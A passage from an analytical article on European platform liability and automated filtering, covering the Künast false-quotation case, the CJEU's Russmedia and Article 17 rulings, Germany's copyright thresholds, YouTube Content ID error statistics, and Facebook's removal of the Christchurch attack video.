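The Frankfurt Higher Regional Court returned to the question on 4 March 2025 in a case about fake advertisements that used Eckart von Hirschhausen, a German doctor (16 W 10/25). The Hamburg authority lists this among the decisions that applied the same approach to personality rights, under which a platform must also act against items with the same core once the victim has reported one unlawful item. Regional courts in Hamburg, Frankfurt and Bonn had reached similar results between 2014 and 2023. None of these courts required a platform to check posts before anyone had reported an infringement.

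A filter limited to advertisements, as in the Barrière case, would block few lawful copies, because hardly anyone has a lawful reason to rerun a fake ad. The Künast meme, however, circulates in ordinary posts, where some people quote it to correct it or argue about it.

### What finding the variants takes

To enforce the Frankfurt order, Meta's software would have to find pictures that resemble the meme, read the words in them, and determine whether those words, in the context of the post, attribute the same false statement to Künast.

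Image matching is the best understood of the three, but for this meme it produces both missed copies and false matches. Moving the text or cropping the photograph can defeat a perceptual hash. Even a copy-detection model recognises only the picture, so it would miss the same quotation beside another photograph of Künast. Changing a few words alters little of the picture, so a loose match threshold would also catch genuine quotations in the same layout.

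The second step uses optical character recognition, software that converts the letters in an image into text. Handwriting, decorative fonts and heavy compression cause mistakes, but clean printed text is easy to recognize. Comparing the result with the forbidden sentence is harder. In German, the false quotation is "Integration fängt damit an, dass Sie als Deutscher mal Türkisch lernen". The real one is "Integration fängt damit an, dass Sie als Deutscher sich ihren Namen mal merken". Nine of the eleven words in the false quotation also occur in the real one. The headline "Deutsche sollen Türkisch lernen" (Germans should learn Turkish) shares only two words with the false quotation, although it makes nearly the same claim. Software that counted shared words would therefore rank Künast's actual remark as closer to the false quotation than the headline is.

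The third step therefore needs a model that compares meanings. A multimodal model, which processes pictures and text together, can take in the photograph, the words on it and the user's own comment. Current models would rarely confuse the two German sentences. The difficult cases are those in which the words stay the same and the post around them changes their effect. Four imagined versions show how little the first two steps settle:

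| Version | Same photograph? | Same words? | Same false claim about Künast? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The quotation in a new layout | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A reworded version beside another photograph | No | Few | Yes |
| Künast's real remark in the original layout | Yes | Mostly | No |
| The meme under the heading "She never said this" | Yes | Yes | No |

The fourth version resembles what a fact-checker would publish. Correctiv, the newsroom that published Nicolaus's article, has debunked the quotation more than once, and Künast has a strong interest in people seeing posts debunking it. A filter that checked only the text would block them.

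The order of the steps also affects the number of errors. Suppose users upload 10,000 pictures of Künast, of which 400 spread the false quotation as real, 100 repeat it to correct, report or mock it, and 9,500 have nothing to do with it. A model that classified every picture with a 5 percent error rate would block 380 harmful posts, 5 lawful quotations and 475 unrelated pictures, so only 44 percent of its blocks would be correct. If a text search first set aside the unrelated pictures, the model would classify 500 posts and block 385, of which 380 would be harmful. A text search that blocked every match without using the model would remove all 100 lawful quotations.

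These numbers are invented, and a good model would make fewer mistakes on pictures unrelated to the quotation. The example also assumes a perfect text search, while a real one would miss some rewordings or let through some unrelated pictures. A useful test would measure errors on lawful quotations separately, because an overall score can be excellent even when the system removes most corrections.

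Better models also raise a legal question that the CJEU did not face in 2019, when it expected automated search tools to spare hosts any independent assessment. Searching for listed words clearly involves no assessment, but determining whether a post endorses a quotation or debunks it does, even when a model does this without any employee's involvement. If the 2019 test was meant to spare hosts excessive work, using such a model may satisfy it. If it was meant to keep private companies from deciding which speech is lawful, it matters little whether the company uses a moderator or a model. The Court's reasoning about the burden on the host supports the first reading, while the interests of users support the second.

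### Why the Federal Court waited

On 18 February 2025 the Federal Court of Justice suspended Künast's case, VI ZR 64/24, to wait for the CJEU's decision in *Russmedia*, case C-492/23. The Frankfurt courts had assessed her claim under the hosting rules in the e-Commerce Directive. The Federal Court of Justice saw that data protection law might also matter, since a picture of a named politician with a quotation is information about a person.

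The outcome looked uncertain when the court paused the case. On 6 February Advocate General Szpunar, who advises the CJEU, had said that a host has no duty to stop others from copying and redistributing the advertisements on its site, though it should secure its processing of personal data. The CJEU went considerably further in its ruling on 2 December.

### Russmedia step by step

An unidentified user of Publi24, Russmedia's classified advertising site, posted an advertisement that falsely presented a woman as offering sexual services and included photographs of her and her telephone number. Publi24 removed it within an hour of her complaint, but copies had already appeared on other websites. Under notice and takedown, this would normally have protected the company. The woman sued in Romania, and the appeal court in Cluj referred the case to the CJEU.

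Woods (2025), in *Image Rights and False Claims, Data Protection and Intermediary Immunity*, explains that the photographs and telephone number in the advertisement were personal data under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law. The advertisement also made a claim about the woman's sex life. Article 9 of the GDPR gives such sensitive data special protection, and the Court held that this protection applies even when the claim is false.

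Under the GDPR, a controller is whoever determines why and how personal data are processed. The Court held that Russmedia was a joint controller with the user who wrote the advertisement, because it published advertisements partly for its own commercial purposes. Its terms let it copy, modify, distribute and transfer what users posted. It also organised how the advertisements appeared and allowed people to post them anonymously. Joint controllers do not necessarily carry equal responsibility, but each has duties under the GDPR.

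Those duties start before an advertisement goes online. A site that knows, or ought to know, that users may post sensitive data must have measures in place to identify advertisements containing such data. It must then check who the advertiser is. If the data concern someone else, the site must refuse the advertisement unless that person has explicitly consented or another GDPR exception applies, according to Loschelder's *EuGH* (2026), a law firm's newsletter.

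Content analysis cannot replace the identity check, because a genuine advertisement for sexual services and a malicious one can contain the same photographs, telephone number and words, and may differ only in who posted them. Even a perfect classifier could detect only that an advertisement contained sensitive data. Publi24 would still have to establish whether the woman in the photograph had placed it.

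The Court also imposed a separate duty on sites to take security measures that prevent other websites from copying advertisements containing sensitive data and publishing them unlawfully. Woods notes that the Court did not make the site strictly liable for every copy, and that it remains unclear which measures would be enough. Unlike a stay-down obligation, this duty concerns the spread of content beyond the service.

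Finally, the Court denied Russmedia the liability exemption for hosts. The e-Commerce Directive does not apply to data protection, so its hosting rules could not limit duties under the GDPR. The Court also stated that these duties could not count as general monitoring, but did not explain why. Woods finds this hard to reconcile with the usual distinction between specific and general monitoring. A platform that compares uploads with a database of known abuse images has a specific target, whereas a platform looking for sensitive data may have to scan everything for an open-ended category.

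### Applying the ruling to social networks

If *Russmedia* applies in full to Facebook, Künast hardly needs the core theory, because Meta would be responsible for each copy from the moment of publication, whether or not she had reported it. Verfassungsblog's *A General Obligation to Monitor* (2025), by the lawyer Erik Tuchtfeld, calls this regime "publish-and-perish". Tuchtfeld expects platforms to install broad AI filters and block doubtful posts, since they would bear the risk if a post that first seemed lawful later proved unlawful. He agrees that Russmedia was a controller, but objects that the Court then set aside the hosting rules in ten paragraphs without asking whether the resulting filters respect freedom of expression. The Court had examined that question at length in 2022, when it approved filtering under the Copyright Directive.

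The Hamburg authority proposed a narrower reading in May 2026. Its view matters in practice because it deals with Facebook, Instagram, YouTube and Google reviews within Germany, although it does not bind the courts. The authority accepts that social networks can be controllers when they distribute personal content in their own interest, for example by ranking it for commercial ends. It then separates the duties by the type of account and by whether anybody has reported the content:

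| | Private accounts | Commercial accounts |
|---|---|---|
| After a report of unlawful personal content | Remove it and act against recognisably identical content | The same |
| Before publication, without any report | Usually no check | Check for sensitive data, possibly with proof of identity |

The authority calls the duty after a report "notice and sweep". It would apply the duty to sensitive data and to other serious violations, such as gross insults or defamation, taking account of what is technically and economically reasonable for the platform. It mentions Künast's case as a possible example. For checks without a report, it distinguishes social networks from marketplaces because people use social networks to express opinions, and delays or mistaken blocks could discourage political debate. It also doubts that software could judge whether an unreported post was as serious as a breach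 of Article 9, and thinks requiring human review of everything would be disproportionate.

One part of this reasoning works less well for social networks than for marketplaces. The authority argues that if a site must check advertisements nobody has reported, it must certainly prevent repeats of reported ones. But the authority rejects the duty to check unreported posts from private accounts, so for those accounts the argument cannot support a duty to prevent repeats. The duty to sweep must then rest on the Court's requirement that a controller act once it knows of a violation, and on *Glawischnig-Piesczek*. That basis is reasonable, but it brings back the limit on independent assessment. The authority also notes that the Court did not find that the GDPR lets a victim demand a ban on future publication, so Künast may still need German law for her injunction even if Meta is a controller.

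Facebook's terms give Meta another argument. In Russmedia, the Court relied partly on the site's freedom to exploit what users posted. Facebook's terms also grant a broad worldwide licence, which the Hamburg authority considers comparable. But according to the passage the authority quotes, Facebook's licence serves only to provide Meta's products to the user. Meta could say that this falls short of the commercial use that made Russmedia a controller. However, the Court mentioned several ways of becoming a controller, and Woods reads them as alternatives, so ranking posts to sell advertising might be enough without any licence. Loschelder also doubts that the ruling automatically carries over, because Russmedia ran a marketplace with anonymous advertisements and Facebook hosts users' posts.

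The scope of the ruling matters for political memes because Article 9 covers data that reveal political opinions. The Hamburg authority leaves open whether the false quotation falls within it. If it does, a post that correctly reports a politician's views on integration may also contain sensitive data. A duty to identify all such posts before publication would reach a large part of ordinary political discussion. Verifying users' identities would not help, since most people who write about politicians are not writing about themselves. Platforms would have to rely on exceptions, such as the one for data that people have manifestly made public themselves. That exception does not cover invented quotations, so software would have to determine whether Künast had actually said the sentence.

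### Keller's objections

Keller (2026), in *In Russmedia Ruling, the GDPR Displaces Europe's Rules for Online Speech*, is sceptical that courts can easily confine the judgment to marketplaces or to particularly harmful content, because the Court's reasons apply to many ordinary platforms. She also argues that platforms may never give courts a chance to narrow it, because their lawyers will advise them to remove content quickly, monitor uploads and settle claims. The largest companies can adapt their existing filters, while smaller rivals that have just adjusted to the Digital Services Act may struggle.

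She argues that the ruling fails the Court's earlier tests on monitoring. Publi24 apparently has to review every post, which the Court had treated as general monitoring in *L'Oréal v eBay*. It also has to assess for itself whether new uploads are lawful, which the Court ruled out in *Glawischnig-Piesczek*. She fears that future claimants will say the Court has redefined general monitoring and will ask for similar duties under the Digital Services Act.

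She considers the identity checks themselves harmful. The Court counted anonymous posting as a reason to treat Publi24 as a controller, and then held that a controller must identify its advertisers. On a site where people advertise sexual services, the company would in effect keep a register of sex workers, some of whom might leave for more dangerous ways of finding clients. The duty to prevent copying also troubles her, because many platforms share posts with other sites on purpose, and EU authorities have fined X 40 million euros for refusing researchers access to its data.

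The objection most relevant to filtering errors concerns appeals. The Digital Services Act requires platforms to tell users when they remove their posts and to let them contest the decision. But data protection authorities and courts have held that the GDPR generally forbids such notices, at least when search engines remove results under the "right to be forgotten". If the same rule applied to social networks, a fact-checker whose post a filter mistook for the Künast meme might never learn why it was removed, and platforms would lose a source of information about their false positives.

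Keller's figures from the search cases give some idea of how many complaints lack a legal basis. Since 2014 people have asked Google to remove nearly seven million web pages from its results, and Google considers 3.2 million of those requests invalid, a little under half. Google has an interest in the count, Keller discloses that she was one of its lawyers in 2014, and requests to a social network may be better or worse founded. Still, the share of invalid requests matters for any rule under which a user's report, without a court decision, triggers a search for matching posts, because one mistakenly accepted report would lead the platform to remove them all. Künast's lawyer, Chan-jo Jun, wants a single report to be enough to clear the whole platform. That works well for her undisputed case, but it could also let a politician remove every copy of an embarrassing quotation that is genuine.

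The narrower reading has a better chance of surviving if courts weigh freedom of expression, as the Hamburg authority does. Keller also wants courts to limit the ruling, but doubts that its wording makes this easy. The CJEU did not weigh freedom of expression in *Russmedia*, where, according to Keller, the company did not file a brief. A case about political speech with Meta as the defendant will raise the question much more directly.

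### The questions of October 2026

The Federal Court resumed Künast's case and heard both sides on 27 October 2026. It referred questions on six points to the CJEU and suspended the proceedings again, without deciding whether Meta must find the variants. Tuchtfeld had suggested in December 2025 that the German judges might use the case to let the CJEU correct *Russmedia*.

According to Unternehmen-Heute, the judges ask whether the operator of a social network that publishes posts without editorial control is fully responsible for them under data protection law. They also ask whether such an operator can rely on the hosting protections in the e-Commerce Directive, and what makes a network a hosting service. A further question, concerning the dispute that began in Frankfurt, is whether a platform only has to check similar content automatically or may also have to assess by hand whether it is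 unlawful.

If the CJEU allows only automatic checks, orders could cover only the versions that software can recognise, and whether lawful quotations stay up would depend on the quality of that software. The CJEU, or the German courts after it, would also have to decide whether a model's judgement of meaning counts as an automatic check. If the CJEU accepts manual assessment, the Frankfurt order could cover more reworded versions and a human reviewer could leave up posts that correct the false quotation, but Meta's costs would grow with the popularity of each false quotation.

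If Meta has no hosting protection for personal data, it may also owe compensation for copies that nobody had reported, and Künast is still seeking damages. The questions refer to the e-Commerce Directive because the dispute began before the Digital Services Act replaced its hosting rules. The Hamburg authority and Loschelder expect the same result under the Act. Woods is less sure, because the Act does not repeat the Directive's exclusion of data protection in the same words and is only "without prejudice" to the GDPR.

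## Copyright filters: Poland v Parliament and Council and YouTube's Content ID

In the defamation cases, the search for copies started from a post that a court had examined. Under EU copyright law, a film studio can send a platform a copy of its film, and the platform must then try to keep the film off its service without a ruling on any particular upload. There is also data on copyright filtering that the defamation cases lack. YouTube has matched uploads against rightsholders' works since 2007, and it publishes how many of the resulting claims its users dispute.

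### From YouTube and Cyando to Article 17

On 22 June 2021, in *YouTube and Cyando*, the CJEU ruled on whether a platform itself infringes copyright when its users upload other people's work, a question EU law had left open for years. The case joined two German disputes. In one, a user had posted music on YouTube without permission (Kluwer Copyright Blog, 2023). In the other, users of the file-hosting service Uploaded had stored medical books there in breach of a scientific publisher's rights.

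The Court held that a platform does not infringe merely by hosting such files. It does infringe if it leaves up a file it knows to be unlawful, or if it knows in general that users share works illegally and fails to install the technical measures a reasonably diligent operator would use. Germany's Federal Court of Justice then gave up its older rule, under which a host that neglected its duties faced an injunction but no claim for damages.

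That judgment applied the law as it stood before Article 17 of the 2019 copyright directive, which member states had to put into effect by 7 June 2021. Article 17 reverses the starting point for services that store large amounts of users' uploads and organise and promote them for profit. It leaves out non-profit encyclopedias, online marketplaces and private cloud storage, among others. A service within its scope counts as making the works available itself, so it needs a licence and cannot rely on the hosting exemption. Without a licence, it escapes liability only if it shows that it has:

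- made best efforts to obtain permission;
- made best efforts, by high industry standards, to keep specific works off the service once rightsholders have supplied the necessary information about them;
- removed works quickly after a well-founded notice, and made best efforts to "prevent their future uploads".

The duty to prevent future uploads is stay-down in the usual sense. The duty to keep specific works off the service goes further, because the platform may have to block a film that nobody has uploaded yet.

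Under Article 17(7), cooperation between platforms and rightsholders must not prevent users from posting lawful material, including quotation, criticism, review, caricature, parody and pastiche. The court orders against Facebook had no such limit. Other paragraphs of Article 17 rule out general monitoring and give users a complaint procedure with human review. The *Überblick über unionsrechtliche Regelungen für Social-Media-Plattformen seit den 2000er Jahren* (2026), a paper by the Bundestag's research service, notes that Article 17 does not expressly require filters.

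### Why the Court accepted prior filtering

In May 2019, Poland asked the CJEU to annul the duties to keep works off a service and to prevent future uploads. If the Court could not separate those duties from the rest of Article 17, Poland wanted the whole article struck down. Poland argued that platforms could comply only by checking everything their users wanted to post.

In its judgment of 26 April 2022, *Poland v European Parliament and Council* (2022), the Court agreed with Poland that platforms have to review content before publication and that large ones can do so only with software. The IPKat's *What does the CJEU judgment in the Polish challenge to Article 17* (2022) highlights paragraph 54, where the Court noted that no alternative to automatic recognition and filtering tools appeared to exist. Article 17 therefore limits users' freedom of expression, and the EU legislature is responsible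 for that limit even though private companies run the filters.

The Court nevertheless found the limit on freedom of expression justified. Poland had proposed keeping only the duties to seek licences and to remove notified works. The Court accepted that this would restrict users less, but held that it would protect rightsholders less effectively. It then relied on several safeguards. Users have a right to the listed exceptions in every member state, platforms have to act only on information from rightsholders, and complaints give users a remedy when a platform blocks something by mistake. The European Commission also had to consult platforms, rightsholders and users, and issue guidance.

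The CJEU repeated its warning from *SABAM v Netlog* about filters that "might not distinguish adequately between unlawful content and lawful content", and held that such a filter would be incompatible with freedom of expression if it could block lawful posts. It also held, drawing on *Glawischnig-Piesczek*, that a platform cannot be obliged to block content if it would have to make its own independent assessment of the work and the exceptions to establish the infringement.

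The duty to users is also stricter than the duty to rightsholders. A platform owes rightsholders its best efforts, but the Court read Article 17(7) as requiring a result for users, namely that lawful uploads stay available. Read literally, that tolerates missed copies but forbids wrongful blocks. The Court cannot have meant that a single wrongful block makes a filter illegal, since it counted the complaint procedure as a safeguard for users whose lawful uploads are blocked. However, it did not quantify how "adequately" a filter must distinguish lawful from unlawful content.

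The statement poses a problem for fingerprint matching, the technology platforms use, because matching does not assess context. If "distinguish" means telling parody from piracy, no system that relies on matching alone meets the requirement, and a platform that blocked every match would breach Article 17. The platform would have to supplement matching or block only some matches.

### Germany's thresholds

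Germany restricted which matches software may act on. Its *Urheberrechts-Diensteanbieter-Gesetz* became law on 31 May 2021, almost a year before the ruling. Section 7 requires platforms to block works at a rightsholder's request and repeats that lawful uploads must stay available. The government explained in the bill that automated procedures should not disproportionately block quotations, caricatures, parodies and pastiches.

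The Act does this with a presumption. A platform must leave an upload online until a complaint has run its course if the upload meets three conditions together:

- It contains less than half of somebody else's work.
- It combines that part with other material.
- The use is minor, or the uploader has flagged it as legally permitted.

A use counts as minor if it earns the uploader no significant money and takes no more than 15 seconds of a film or soundtrack, 160 characters of a text, or 125 kilobytes of a picture. Pictures may be used whole because part of a picture is seldom useful. Before software blocks an extract over these limits, the platform must tell the uploader about the rightsholder's blocking request, explain that the use needs a legal exception, and let the uploader flag it as covered by one. If the software finds the match only after publication, the upload is presumed lawful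 for 48 hours even without a flag.

Suppose a hobbyist posts a one-minute sketch mocking a two-hour thriller. It includes 12 seconds of the film, the rest is the hobbyist's own acting, and the video earns nothing. The studio has supplied a reference copy and asked for blocking. The software finds the 12 seconds, which are under 0.2 percent of the film, sit among other material and fall below the 15-second limit. The sketch stays online. The platform informs the studio, which may complain, and an impartial person must decide within a week at most. Small changes to the facts give different results:

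| Upload | Minor use? | Result when the software finds a match |
|---|---|---|
| 12 seconds of the film, no income | Yes | Stays online |
| 25 seconds, flagged as parody | No | Stays online |
| 25 seconds, no flag | No | Software may block it |
| 12 seconds, video earns real money, flagged | No | Stays online |
| A whole 40-second advertisement with a mocking new voice-over | No | Software may block it, flagged or not |

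The last row shows a common form of parody, which gets no presumption because it uses the entire work. It may still be lawful, and Section 7 requires lawful uploads to remain available, but the uploader has to win a complaint first. Conversely, a 14-second film clip placed beside an unrelated joke may not fall under any exception, yet it stays up unless the rightsholder complains.

The Act relies on quantities that software can measure, such as seconds, kilobytes and shares of a work, instead of requiring filters to recognise parody. It accepts the resulting mistakes, favouring users for short extracts and rightsholders for long, unflagged ones.

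Rightsholders have some protection against errors that go against them. The platform pays for presumptively lawful uses while they are online. A trusted rightsholder can have an upload blocked during the complaint if a person has checked it and leaving it online would do serious economic harm. If the rightsholder asks, the thresholds do not protect clips of films and live sport until the first broadcast has finished, because footage of a goal, for example, is worth most in the minutes after it is scored.

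The Act also penalises abuse by uploaders and by those who request blocking. An uploader who repeatedly flags without justification temporarily loses the right to flag. Anyone who intentionally or carelessly demands that a platform block a work they do not own, or one in the public domain, owes damages to the platform and the user. After an abusive request against a public-domain work, the platform must also make best efforts to prevent the work from being blocked again. This is in effect a stay-up duty, and it requires a separate database.

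### The pastiche ruling of April 2026

What a filter must leave up depends on how broadly courts interpret the copyright exceptions. On 14 April 2026, in case C-590/23, the CJEU defined one of the vaguest, pastiche. The case concerned the 1997 song "Nur mir", which looped about two seconds of rhythm copied from Kraftwerk's 1977 track "Metall auf Metall". According to the Court's press release, *The Court of Justice clarifies the scope of the exception for 'pastiche'* (2026), a pastiche evokes an existing work, differs noticeably from it, and uses some of its characteristic elements in an artistic or creative dialogue that is recognisable as such. Stylistic imitation, tribute, humour and criticism can qualify, but concealed imitation and plagiarism do not.

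The maker's intention is irrelevant, and it is enough that somebody who knows the original would recognise the pastiche. Wolters Kluwer's *All you need is dialogue* observes that every parody now also seems to count as pastiche. It adds that the "dialogue" requirement remains open-ended and depends on the facts of each case, so national courts will have to work out its limits.

Part of the test is easy for a filter, since fingerprinting can establish that a song contains the Kraftwerk rhythm. It is very hard for a filter to decide whether a knowledgeable listener would hear a dialogue between the two works, because that requires a judgement about both of them on which two critics could differ.

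The German thresholds help only partly. A commercial single like "Nur mir" earns money, so it cannot be a minor use and its uploader would have to flag it. The wording also does not make clear whether a two-second loop that runs throughout a song counts as two seconds or as the length of the song. And since intention does not matter, a musician may have made a lawful pastiche without knowing about the exception. Nobody would then flag it, and the software may block it.

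### What YouTube reports

Content ID, YouTube's matching system, predates all of these rules. Arnórsson, Bechtold and colleagues (2026) describe it in *Platform Governance and Automated Enforcement*, a preliminary draft. Rightsholders supply reference files, and the software compares a fingerprint of every upload with them. For music, it looks first for the same recording and then for the same melody, so it can catch cover versions. Each rightsholder decides in advance whether to block matching videos, collect advertising revenue from them, or only track them. YouTube calls the result a claim. A separate feature is a stay-down system in the strict sense, because it automatically stops copies of videos that YouTube has removed for copyright reasons. YouTube says this feature prevented more than four million uploads in the second half of 2023.

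TorrentFreak's *YouTube Processed 2.5 Billion Content ID Copyright Claims in 2025* gives the latest figures. Content ID made 2,502,941,368 claims in 2025, 14 percent more than in 2024 and over 99 percent of all copyright actions on the site. Only 4,454 rightsholders used it. In the second half of 2023, software made 99.63 percent of the claims automatically and rightsholders made the rest by hand. Uploaders disputed 12,840,608 claims in 2025, or 0.51 percent, and won 67.42 percent of those disputes.

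From this it is easy to compute a number of wrong claims:

12,840,608 × 0.6742 ≈ 8.66 million, or about 0.35 percent of all claims.

That is some 24,000 a day. It is also equivalent to a precision of 99.65 percent, if every undisputed claim was correct.

The calculation needs correcting in both directions. Under YouTube's rules, an uploader wins a dispute if the claimant releases the claim or does not answer within 30 days, so a rightsholder may have let a valid claim lapse. Arnórsson and colleagues cite Berkowitz's 2023 study of 29 claims, in which rightsholders expressly released eight and let the other 21 expire. A sample of 29 can hardly establish a pattern for YouTube as a whole, but if the same proportions held, rightsholders would have expressly released only about 2.4 million claims in 2025.

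A lost dispute does not prove that the claim was right, because the claimant decides the dispute. An uploader who loses can appeal, and the claimant must then either release the claim or file a formal legal removal request. In 2025 uploaders won 75 percent of these appeals. Rightsholders who had rejected a dispute often dropped the claim once keeping it required a legal statement.

The undisputed claims matter far more than either correction. There were about 2.49 billion of them, so even a small error rate among them swamps the 8.66 million:

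| Wrong claims among the undisputed | All wrong claims in 2025 | Share of all claims |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8.7 million | 0.35% |
| 1% | 34 million | 1.3% |
| 5% | 133 million | 5.3% |
| 10% | 258 million | 10.3% |

YouTube's figures do not show which row is closest to the truth. Applying the 67 percent success rate to the undisputed claims would be a mistake, because people dispute the claims they think they can beat.

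Most of these claims do not block anything, because rightsholders chose to earn money from more than 90 percent of them in 2025. A wrong claim therefore usually means lost advertising revenue. However, according to YouTube's *Learn about copyright claims*, YouTube blocks Shorts (its short vertical videos) of one to three minutes while a claim is active, whatever the rightsholder chose. The figures count claims, not videos, and one upload can attract several.

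### What a low dispute rate proves

YouTube treats the rarity of disputes as a sign that its tuning works. Its best evidence is that in the second half of 2023, uploaders disputed 0.42 percent of automatic claims and 0.97 percent of manual ones, a difference it attributes to years of work on its tools. This comparison is better evidence than the dispute rate alone, because whatever discourages people from disputing should affect both kinds of claim. But rightsholders make manual claims on uses the software has missed, including the fleeting ones most likely to be quotation or parody. Uploaders may dispute manual claims more often because these cases are harder, and a higher error rate among people would then be weak evidence of how often the software is right.

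The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a US digital rights group, responded to YouTube's first report in 2021 by arguing that users have neither the time nor the money to press for improvements, and cannot leave in protest because no comparable platform exists.

YouTube's procedure gives uploaders reason to drop a dispute. If a claimant responds to an appeal with a removal request, the uploader may lose the video and receive a copyright strike, a formal mark against the channel. According to YouTube's figures for late 2023, uploaders abandoned 94 percent of the 1.4 million disputes they lost. Of about 82,000 failed appeals, 84 percent ended when the uploader cancelled the appeal or deleted the video. Uploaders filed a counter notification, the legal request to restore a removed video, in only 2,996 cases.

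Some of those people must have realised they were in the wrong, so the drop-off cannot measure deterrence. Uploaders also object more often when they have more to lose. In 2025 they contested 9.9 percent of removals requested through YouTube's public web form, about nineteen times the rate for Content ID claims. Part of the gap reflects abuse, as YouTube considered more than 6 percent of web-form requests likely false claims of ownership. Another part is probably that a removal takes down the video, while most Content ID claims only take the advertising revenue, which gives uploaders whose videos earn nothing little reason to object.

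Objecting does not always work either. In October 2026 a company called Media Nov Records used an automated tool to claim the musician Samantha Shokin's recording of a 19th-century Bulgarian folk song. Novaknown's *YouTube Pulled a Musician's Song on an AI Content Mill's Automated Claim* (2026) reports that YouTube removed the video, put a strike on the channel and rejected both of Shokin's appeals. The claim had no basis, and Media Nov dropped it within minutes of an email from the news site 404 Media. It was a removal request, so it falls outside the Content ID figures.

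The low dispute rate is therefore weak evidence about accuracy. It does make some high error rates implausible. If half of all claims had been wrong, well over a billion wrong claims a year would have gone unchallenged, even though some of the uploaders had money at stake. But the dispute rate cannot show whether the error rate is 0.35 percent or several percent, which is the difference between a good filter and a mediocre one.

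### An audit from outside

Arnórsson and colleagues tested Content ID by uploading a variety of sound recordings and compositions whose copyright status they already knew. They found that its matching was generally accurate, but that it flagged nearly half of the uploads it should have left alone.

The cause was often the information attached to the reference files. YouTube does not require rightsholders to state when a copyright expires, so a claim can continue after the copyright has ended, until a user disputes it. The system also failed to account for works that were protected in some countries and free in others.

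YouTube acknowledges that a single bad reference file can affect thousands of videos. It gives the example of a news channel that uploaded NASA's public-domain footage of a Mars rover, after which Content ID made claims against other users of the footage, including NASA. In such a case the fingerprints match perfectly and the error is in the reference database, so a stricter match threshold would not have prevented the claim against NASA.

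A false positive rate of nearly one half and YouTube's numbers can both be right. Suppose people upload 1,000 videos with recognisable music, and in 20 of them nobody has a valid claim. If Content ID flags half of those 20 and 90 percent of the other 980, it makes 892 claims, of which 10, or 1.1 percent, are wrong. If nobody had a valid claim in 200 of the 1,000 videos, about 12 percent of claims would be wrong. In the earlier example of the unlawful photograph, the target was so rare that even a tiny false positive rate made precision low. Protected music is common on YouTube, so precision can be high even when the filter wrongly flags many of the few uploads that are free to use. Those uploads include people's own performances of old folk songs and classical pieces, and wrong claims against them barely affect an average over billions of claims.

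The audit also measured missed matches, which don't appear in dispute data because nobody disputes a claim that Content ID fails to make. Content ID flagged about 90 percent of works represented by the major labels but roughly 50 percent of those from other labels. Arnórsson and colleagues caution that smaller rightsholders may have no direct access to the system, may register only part of their catalogue, or may decide that the fees outweigh the income. The gap therefore reflects who has registered their works as well as how well the software recognises them.

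## The Christchurch attack video

The figures that Facebook published for one video in 2019 include copies that its filter missed, unlike YouTube's dispute data. The video was a Facebook Live stream of the 15 March attack in Christchurch, New Zealand, in which a gunman killed 51 people at two mosques. No court had ordered Facebook to remove the video, but the company banned it under its own rules. It then tried to keep the video off its service, as a stay-down obligation would have required, while users kept uploading new versions.

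### What Facebook counted

The original stream had fewer than 200 views while it was live, and nobody reported it until 12 minutes after it had ended, according to *Update on New Zealand* by Facebook's deputy general counsel, Chris Sonderby (2019). Facebook removed the video within minutes of hearing from the New Zealand police, after about 4,000 views. By then, a user of the message board 8chan had posted a link to a copy on a file-sharing site.

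Facebook's classifiers had not flagged the stream either. Guy Rosen, its vice-president for product management, explained in *A Further Update on New Zealand Terrorist Attack* that a classifier needs thousands of examples to learn from, and that attacks filmed live are rare. Software might also confuse them with live-streamed video games, and thousands of false alarms could make the real video hard for reviewers to find. Once Facebook had the original, it could switch from classifying to matching. It hashed the video and automatically removed uploads that looked similar.

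In the first 24 hours, Facebook removed about 1.5 million copies of the video. Its software blocked more than 1.2 million of these at upload, and Facebook removed the other 300,000 or so after users had posted them.

300,000 ÷ 1,500,000 = 20 percent

About one in five detected copies therefore got past the upload filter. Ofcom's *The Buffalo Attack* (2022), a report on a later shooting, mistakenly adds the 1.2 million to the 1.5 million, which would put that share above half. Sonderby described the 1.2 million as part of the 1.5 million.

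The 20 percent is a share of the copies that Facebook found, and the share of all copies must be higher if Facebook overlooked any. A copy that passed the filter and escaped notice afterwards is in neither of Facebook's numbers. The effect depends on how many such copies there were:

| Copies Facebook never found | All copies uploaded | Share that got past the filter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.5 million | 20% |
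| 100,000 | 1.6 million | 25% |
| 300,000 | 1.8 million | 33% |
| 900,000 | 2.4 million | 50% |

The first row is certainly too optimistic. *Broken Promises*, a report by the American watchdog group Tech Transparency Project, describes copies that were still on Facebook a year later. Facebook later raised its total to 4.5 million, but that number covers all content related to the attack, so it can't be used to extend the calculation.

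The 20 percent figure is hard to use as a measure of the software for two other reasons. Facebook counted uploads, not people, so a user who was blocked repeatedly added to the 1.2 million each time. The total also covers the whole first day, including any time before Facebook had hashes for the versions in circulation.

### Why the copies differed

Perceptual hashes tolerate small changes to a picture but fail on large ones. Rosen blamed the missed copies on the number of different versions, of which Facebook found more than 800 that were visually distinct. One group of users worked together to re-upload versions edited to escape detection. Many more people changed the video unintentionally, by recording it from a television or computer screen and sharing the recording. Websites recut it to attract visitors, and television channels broadcast parts of it.

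Rosen contrasted this with official propaganda from groups such as ISIS, on which Facebook's matching had worked very well. Mainstream media do not rebroadcast that material and few ordinary users share it, so it changes less as it spreads. A filter's record on propaganda is therefore weak evidence of how well it will handle a video that is widely covered in the news.

A version that looks too different from those on the list gets through until somebody finds it and adds its hash. Facebook's main response was audio matching, which was then experimental. It compares soundtracks, so it can recognise a recording whose picture has changed too much for the image software, but it can also match a news bulletin that plays the same sound. Facebook also began reconsidering how quickly reviewers look at streams that have just ended, and later restricted Facebook Live for people who had broken certain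 rules.

### The shared hash database

Facebook shared hashes of the 800 versions with other companies through a database run by the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism (GIFCT), a non-profit that technology companies founded in 2017. A member that finds a qualifying image, video or document computes its hash and adds the hash to the database with a label. Other members compare the hash with what their own users post. GIFCT supports cryptographic and perceptual hashes, and members share no user data.

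GIFCT (2025) reported in its annual review that the database held about 2.3 million hashes at the end of 2024. They represented roughly 408,000 distinct items: 330,000 images, 78,000 videos and 200 texts. The organisation had 33 member platforms, and 24 of those on its list were using the database or connecting to it. Seven more members joined in 2025, including TikTok, Roblox and the AI company Anthropic, according to GIFCT's *Our Impact in 2025* (2026).

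At first, the database covered only images and videos from groups on the United Nations sanctions list for al-Qaeda and ISIS. After Christchurch, GIFCT began to accept footage that attackers film of their own violence, and after a review in 2021 it also accepted their manifestos and links to places that host such material. Each member decides under its own terms what to do with a match, so adding a hash does not automatically remove content from other members' services.

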